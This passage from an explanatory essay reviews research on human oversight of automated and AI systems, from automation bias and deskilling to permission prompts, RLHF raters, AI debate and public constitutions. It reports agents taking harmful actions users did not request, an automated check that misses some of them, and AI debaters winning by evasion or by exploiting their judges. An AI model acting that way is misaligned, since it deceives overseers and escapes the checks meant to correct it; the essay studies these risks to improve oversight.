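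Bainbridge suggested remedies that did not require companies to give up automation. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could make the computer decide in a way that people can follow, even if another way is more efficient. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She also warned that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of her paper three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

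### Automation bias

Bainbridge's operators miss faults because they have stopped watching, but people who are watching can also accept a machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's bad advice.

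Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found two kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They did worse on the monitoring task than participants without it. Some also followed a wrong recommendation even though it contradicted their training and other instruments that they knew to be accurate.

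Explanations can make this worse. In the explainable AI study *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

Later experiments were more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people think for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the more effective designs. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did reduce over-reliance when they made checking the answer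 much easier than working it out from scratch. Explanations therefore seem to help overseers by making answers easier to check, and to do harm if they merely sound convincing.

### Whether two judges are better than one

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. The paper expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) to compare tasks with different scoring.

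People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (the plausible range was 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. On average, showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one earlier study. The screen layout and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks.

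| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no way of knowing which of the AI's answers to overrule.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a better AI makes a reviewer's job harder. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct answers. The reviewer changes the system's accuracy by

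*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

For the hotel reviews, *e* is 27 per cent. A reviewer who corrected a third of the errors would add 9 percentage points to accuracy, but overturning 18 per cent of the correct answers would subtract 13, which would produce the drop from 73 to 69. If the AI is wrong only once in a hundred cases, a reviewer who catches half of its errors but overturns one correct answer in fifty makes the system less accurate, because there are so few errors to catch.

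However, accuracy is calculated by counting all errors equally, even though some do far more harm than others. If a missed error does a hundred times as much harm as a needless rejection, the same reviewer is well worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues measured average performance on each experiment's own scale, so their result is a poor guide to whether people catch rare and disastrous errors. About 85 per cent of their results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. For tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, although the gain was not statistically significant.

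In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, which is how most organisations set up human oversight. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did best. Their results were slightly positive, but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion.

### Loss of skill

An overseer may know enough to check an AI's work when it is introduced but know less a year later. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen, and pooled trials suggest they raise the share of examinations in which doctors find an adenoma by about eight percentage points.

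Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform without the AI tool after it has been introduced. Four Polish centres had introduced it at the end of 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, performed both sets. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

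The researchers did not assign the "before" and "after" patients at random. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and noted that the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could still explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed. It would also be surprising if doctors with decades of practice lost a skill in three months. They may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the tool's help.

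A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that tends to rise and fall with adenoma detection.

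| Doctors, working without AI | Before using AI | After using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The apparent rise among less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Those doctors had found more polyps while using the AI, but the benefit did not last after they stopped using it, so they had not learned much from it either.

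The Norwegian study lasted longer than the Polish one, but it used different software and a different measure, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, its results make a fall as steep as Poland's unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. Together, the studies do not prove that deskilling occurs in colonoscopy. Hospitals have good reason to keep measuring it, because a doctor who finds less on her own is also less likely to catch what the AI misses.

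The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a deadlier example, though it is impossible to separate lost skill from other causes in a single accident. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. They had several minutes in which they could have recovered by pointing the nose down. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, in which pilots monitor more than they steer.

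The stall warning also misled the pilots. When the angle of the wings became too extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died.

### The moral crumple zone

Many news reports blamed the crash on the pilots. Elish, the anthropologist who studied the nurses at Duke, uses the case to introduce the moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it. The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the driver, whereas blaming the human operator protects the technology's reputation.

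Elish finds the same pattern at Three Mile Island. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed unfairly just after a sudden, widely reported accident, before anyone has investigated its causes.

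The 2018 Uber crash is her main example involving AI. The test car had a human operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the US accident investigators (NTSB), describes how little the car did to help the operator. The car's software detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

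According to the NTSB's full report, the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had designed it to do. It sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The Volvo's own emergency brakes were off because they could interfere with Uber's system. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with those brakes on, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of them.

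The operator could have prevented the crash too. She had a clear view of the pedestrian for all 5.6 seconds but was looking down for most of them, and she had spent 34 per cent of the drive looking down. According to records, a television programme was streaming to her phone. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone.

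Uber had made such inattention more likely. The operator had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Uber filmed its operators, but investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at her videos before the crash. In Bainbridge's terms, Uber had given one person a dull monitoring task, at night, with no alarm that would sound in time.

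The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. Prosecutors, however, declined to charge Uber, and the operator received three years' supervised probation in 2023, according to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

The label "moral crumple zone" only partly fits this case. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the Uber operator had the information and the power to prevent the accident, and she was not doing the job she had agreed to. But she alone faced criminal punishment for a failure that Uber could have predicted.

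When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car. A camera system now sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Engineers removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency brakes on and changed the software to account for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The record links these technical changes to the reviews that followed the crash. Researchers had warned for decades about handing control back to an inattentive person, but Uber acted on the problem only after someone died. According to Elish, Google's self-driving project had already decided that it could not solve the handover problem and had stopped pursuing cars that would need a person to take over in difficult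 moments.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic changed a similar safeguard after studying how people used it. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The company built an alternative called auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

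Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate for permission prompts had reached 97 per cent. This figure is weak evidence of careless review on its own, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. But a quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off altogether. Each prompt interrupts work that the user wants to finish, so users have an incentive not to review commands carefully.

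Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would catch a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused just six commands that the check had allowed, so having them review what it let through would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

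Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the fading attention that Bainbridge described. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain why about five in six of the testers who saw the command early approved it. They may not have read or understood it, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage.

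That last possibility is the study's main weakness. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. A programmer whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual. Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

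The company's evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

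The check is unlikely to have scored well simply by blocking nearly everything, since in Anthropic's earlier tests it blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The same version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic admitted that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company compares auto mode with typical users, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

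Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, while business customers on the Enterprise plan still had to switch it on. This meets the standard for a documented change because Anthropic published what it altered and gave its findings about human behaviour as a reason. Those findings came from the company's own data, not academic research. Another reason was to let agents work for longer without interruption, so nobody can say whether the safety findings alone would have been enough.

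Willison (2026), an outside developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting attacks. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, an approach close to the top of Leveson's ranking of safety measures.

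In Anthropic's data, users approved 97 per cent of single commands but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. People evidently do exercise judgement when a decision is big enough to be worth their time. Perhaps companies should ask for human approval less often, and about bigger decisions, rather than replace it.

The rejection rate does not establish this reading, though it is a sensible one. A user who rejects a plan because it is clumsy or isn't what she had in mind might still miss a dangerous step in it. Researchers could test this by hiding such steps in plans and counting how many people catch them, as Anthropic did with commands. Bainbridge's work also suggests that someone whom the agent consults only twice a day will know less about what it has been doing, and may be poorly placed to judge the large decisions. An agent that asks fewer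 questions would therefore have to give the user better information about what it did between them.

### Article 14 and the case against oversight rules

European law will soon require human oversight for many AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that affect people's jobs, credit or welfare benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

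- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

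These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act deals fairly directly with overseers' knowledge and authority, but does much less about their time and incentives. An overseer can have full power to override a system and still have forty cases to clear by the end of the day. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Making them aware of automation bias is also a modest remedy, because participants in the flight simulation trusted the computer over instruments they knew to be accurate.

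In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm by letting a government adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. The person's presence makes the algorithm look legitimate without making it safe. It also shifts responsibility from the officials who bought the system and the company that built it to the front-line worker who clicks "approve", putting her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

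Green would shift the burden of proof to public agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and provide evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. The bird-watchers in Vaccaro and colleagues' example improved considerably on an AI's answers, and clinicians at the TREWS hospitals evaluated most of the system's alerts. People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as the chance to explain their circumstances to someone who can make an exception. But because oversight works in some settings and fails in others, his demand for evidence in each case is reasonable. Anthropic's study, although limited, shows that an organisation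 can gather some of this evidence with little effort by inserting a known error into the work and counting how many overseers stop it. A welfare office could test its caseworkers this way before relying on them to catch a model's mistakes.

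## Whose judgements train and steer AI models

Caseworkers and programmers who oversee AI usually judge one output at a time. The people who rate a model's answers during training have a wider influence, because their ratings affect how the model answers everyone.

### From a rating to a reward

A newly built language model can continue text but has no particular tendency to be helpful or to refuse dangerous requests. Developers commonly teach it both habits through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides this process into four steps.

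1. Raters rank several answers to the same prompt, for example by how harmful they are.
2. If several people rated the same answers, the developer combines their ratings, often by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the results to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer.
4. The developer adjusts the main model so that it gives answers with higher scores.

The reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, so it applies the raters' preferences, good and bad, to all of them. If raters tended to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the main model would learn to sound confident. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the ratings directly, but they have the same problem. Developers also use other signals, including users' thumbs-up and judgements by AI models.

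### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that two contractors preferred the same answer about 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI told them to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor could therefore prefer one answer in training and a different one in evaluation without changing her own views.

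Raters' pay varies widely. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, paid raters at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. The 3,603 people who contributed to the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) earned between $28 and $90, depending on their country and education. A 2023 investigation by *Time* found that Kenyan workers took home no more than about $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse that OpenAI used to build a filter. It is unclear how much pay affects the ratings.

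Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear what they want raters to do. Raters might extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, and should then be asked something like "Which best fits company policy?" They might provide evidence, either about facts or about what their community finds offensive. Or they might have authority to decide, as representatives of the public. A disagreement between raters is a mistake for the developer to correct if they are only applying company policy, but may be something the developer needs to know about if they represent the public.

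People often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, so some disagreement reflects neither mistakes nor values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research from the 1960s in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Raters can also understand a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows that the verdicts depend heavily on which raters are included, but it does not show that the remaining raters were right.

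Raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect their judgements in some tasks. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. But *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which asked 550 raters how an assistant should act in various situations, found similar overall preferences across nationalities, ages and genders. Those averages could hide disagreement about particular situations.

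Outside researchers usually can't investigate any of this in a developer's data, because the available datasets typically contain only the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

### Testing the human judge

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that safety researchers should study raters as carefully as they study models. They reasoned that if developers train AI on people's judgements, the result depends on how good those judgements are. People have biases and limited knowledge, and a more capable model may give wrong answers that sound plausible to them. Whether a training method can work despite these problems is a question about human psychology that researchers can answer only by experiment.

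Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a method that *AI safety via debate* (2018) had proposed for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which wins. In one example, an AI recommends a holiday in Bali and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller has to judge these points but doesn't have to think of them. Developers would train both AIs to win, hoping that lying would lose because the opponent could expose it.

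Debate works only if the judge responds to good arguments. Irving and Askell suspected that it amplifies the judge's ability. A good enough judge would reach answers she could not have found alone, while a judge below some threshold would reward the AI that best exploited her biases. They did not know whether people were above that threshold. AI was then too weak to debate in ordinary language, so they suggested starting with human debaters, which would require social scientists but no machine learning.

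OpenAI ran such experiments, and Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report *Debate update* describes how dishonest debaters could win by being evasive or ambiguous. The researchers changed the rules to prevent this, for example by letting debaters cross-examine each other. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, long chains of reasoning with an error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. If an argument has a hundred steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks five at random has a one in twenty chance of finding the error.

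Debate also did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two other early studies with human debaters, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Later results were better. The three studies below used questions with two possible answers and compared debate with advice from a single expert, who argued for the right answer only half the time.

| Study | Debaters | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with one adviser |
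|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about short stories that the judges had not read. The debaters, mostly from a university debating team, could show the judge short quotations. When GPT-4 replaced them, debate helped judges no more than a single adviser did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also found that human judges were less accurate when weaker AI models debated, so debate seems to need skilled debaters.

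For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6 per cent of sessions with debate. The advantage of debate was smaller among sceptics and not statistically significant.

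In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which is why accuracy started low. After a debate, accuracy was still only modestly better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

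AI judges would be cheaper than people, but the evidence on them is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were 78.5 per cent accurate, which was better than the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made one AI judge significantly more accurate and one small model much worse, and it did not clearly help most of the others.

These experiments support debate as an aid to human judgement, but they do not show whether honesty is the winning strategy, as Irving and Askell asked. Both Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues told existing models to argue a side, rather than training them over many rounds to win over human judges. Such training might teach an AI to find weaknesses in its judges that the experiments did not reveal. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which AI debaters trained with a weaker AI judge gave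 better answers in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. No developer seems to have reported training a released model through debates judged by people.

### Did the laboratories hire social scientists?

OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company planned to hire social scientists full time. Later that year, OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team worked on debate, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, links the team's work to the call for research on the human side of safety. In 2022, DeepMind advertised for a cognitive scientist to design experiments with people, and did not require machine learning experience. More recently, Google DeepMind advertised for a *Senior Psychologist or Sociologist* to turn psychological knowledge into technical safety protocols, with interviews due from January 2026.

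Job adverts show that companies wanted a few specialists, but not how many they hired or what those people changed. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has so far had "a limited role" in how companies develop advanced AI.

The clearest response to the 2019 paper has come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving is now chief scientist and Voudouris works on alignment. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, draws on the paper for a list of open questions. One is whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve training. Carro and colleagues' voting results suggest it might.

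### What a majority vote hides

Better judges can help with questions that have a correct answer. But people also disagree about what is offensive or harmful, and a majority vote can hide who disagrees.

Suppose ten raters decide whether a chatbot's joke about wheelchair users is acceptable. The two raters who use wheelchairs both call the joke harmful, and one of the other eight agrees. The remaining seven see nothing wrong with it, so the joke passes by seven votes to three, and the reward model learns to score such jokes as acceptable.

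The developer could record that 30 per cent of raters objected. This would preserve the disagreement but wouldn't show that the raters the joke insulted all agreed. Hiring a thousand raters with the same mix of backgrounds would only make the developer more certain of the same result. Random selection may not help either. If wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of the population, about four in five random panels of ten will not include any.

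In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to make the choice of raters explicit. They trained a model to predict how each rater would judge a new piece of text, based on that rater's background and past ratings. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of whom use wheelchairs, and the system selects raters who match and predicts their judgements.

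In the example, the system might predict that every wheelchair user would object and that each of the other jurors had a one in eight chance of objecting. A jury of 12 with six wheelchair users would average 6.75 objections, so the joke would fail, but a jury with two would average 3.25, and the joke would pass. When Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to choose juries, their choices changed 14 per cent of the system's decisions.

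Jury learning leaves open which jury is right. Coyne's distinction helps explain why a developer might give wheelchair users half the seats. If raters provide evidence about harm, the people a joke targets may know more about its effects. If raters have authority as representatives of the public, the developer needs a different argument, such as fairness to a group that would always lose the vote. Jury learning also relies on predictions, and two raters are far too few to show what wheelchair users in general think.

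Two datasets provide much more evidence about such disagreements. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built one of them, DICES, mostly at Google. In its first set, people in the United States and India rated the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. In its second set, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. Using this kind of data, Homan and colleagues found that ethnicity and gender together affected what people considered unsafe, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Analysing only ethnicity or only gender could miss this.

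PRISM, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. People from different backgrounds raised different topics, and the highest-rated models varied depending on whose ratings the researchers counted. A company that recruited raters in a single country could therefore choose a different model than a company that recruited worldwide.

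Ratings can also miss preferences that none of the answers satisfy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, found that people's preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading models. If a rater wants a blunt reply and both options are diplomatic, her choice between them cannot show that preference. The researchers therefore made the options deliberately different and told raters to follow their own opinion instead of a rulebook.

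Employees of large AI companies have helped to build the datasets, but it is hard to tell whether those companies use similar methods for their main models. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers usually train reward models to predict the majority's choice, and remove or give less weight to cases with a lot of disagreement. Coyne finds that developers often give only partial reasons, or none, in their technical reports for how they select raters and combine their judgements. There seems to be no public record of a leading developer using jury learning to train a released model.

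### Letting the public write the rules

Developers can also ask people what the rules should be instead of inferring them from thousands of ratings. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method makes this easier because it trains a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. An AI compares possible answers using instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of individual raters.

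In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public write the list of rules for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable proposals, 275 remained.

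The researchers did not simply select the most popular statements. Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and a rule is supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller. The rule would have the support of 80 per cent of all participants, but it would score only 0.475, well below the effective cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score gives some protection to any group large enough for Polis to detect, but probably not to the two wheelchair users among ten raters, because they might vote like everyone else on most other questions.

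About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and meeting the needs of disabled people, and tended to describe what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The two models did equally well in mathematics and language tests, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability. The models also handled controversial subjects differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model was more likely to decline to give an opinion on political questions.

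These differences fit the public's rules, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between rules, and they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, though it may affect them too.

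The experiment led Anthropic to change the training of a commercial model in response to public input. According to the model card for Claude 3, released in 2024, the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution, drawn from this research. Anthropic adopted this one principle rather than the public's whole constitution.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not.

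### Participation without power

Critics object that such exercises can make a company's decisions look democratic without giving anyone else power over them. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, described citizen participation as a ladder. She put consultation on the middle rungs, which she called tokenism, because officials could listen to people and then ignore them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing" in AI.

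Much of this criticism applies to the constitution experiment. The researchers chose the participants, the voting rule and the cut-off, and the participants could not require Anthropic to release the model. The researchers also removed some proposals because they thought a constitution could not implement them. One was that AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot could not do in 2023. An AI agent with email access now could, so the public might reasonably want to debate that rule. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients had similarly little power, since the city accepted its advice on details but not its request to stop the project.

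One reply is that people can influence a decision without having a veto. Disabled users may benefit from the principle in Claude's constitution even though the public could not force Anthropic to adopt it. Huang and colleagues also published the votes and their method, so outsiders can check which proposals they left out. But this influence lasts only as long as the company wants it. To make it more secure, Coyne suggests that a developer could commit in advance to accepting a representative panel's rulings, much as governments create independent agencies and leave them to make decisions.

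There is also a case for not putting some safety rules to a vote. Most people cannot judge whether an answer about a virus would help someone build a weapon, and the specialists who can may be unable to explain their judgement publicly without revealing dangerous information. A mistake could also kill people in countries that had no vote. Democracies already protect some rights from majorities for related reasons, and Coyne accepts that raters' authority may need limits.

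This argument is convincing for technical judgements about danger, but safety rules also involve choices about who bears the burden. A strict filter might stop a few attackers while denying thousands of nurses and students an answer about poisons. Specialists can estimate both numbers, but they can't determine from their expertise how many of those refusals are justified to stop one attacker. A public panel could make that choice by selecting from rules that specialists had judged safe enough. Someone would still have to decide what counts as safe enough, and companies that sell AI models have a financial interest in that decision.

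## What repeated use does to people

Paid raters judge one answer at a time. People who use the finished model may talk to it every day for months, and the effect on them can depend on the whole series of conversations. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "interaction harm" for harm that arises over many exchanges and is not present in any single answer.

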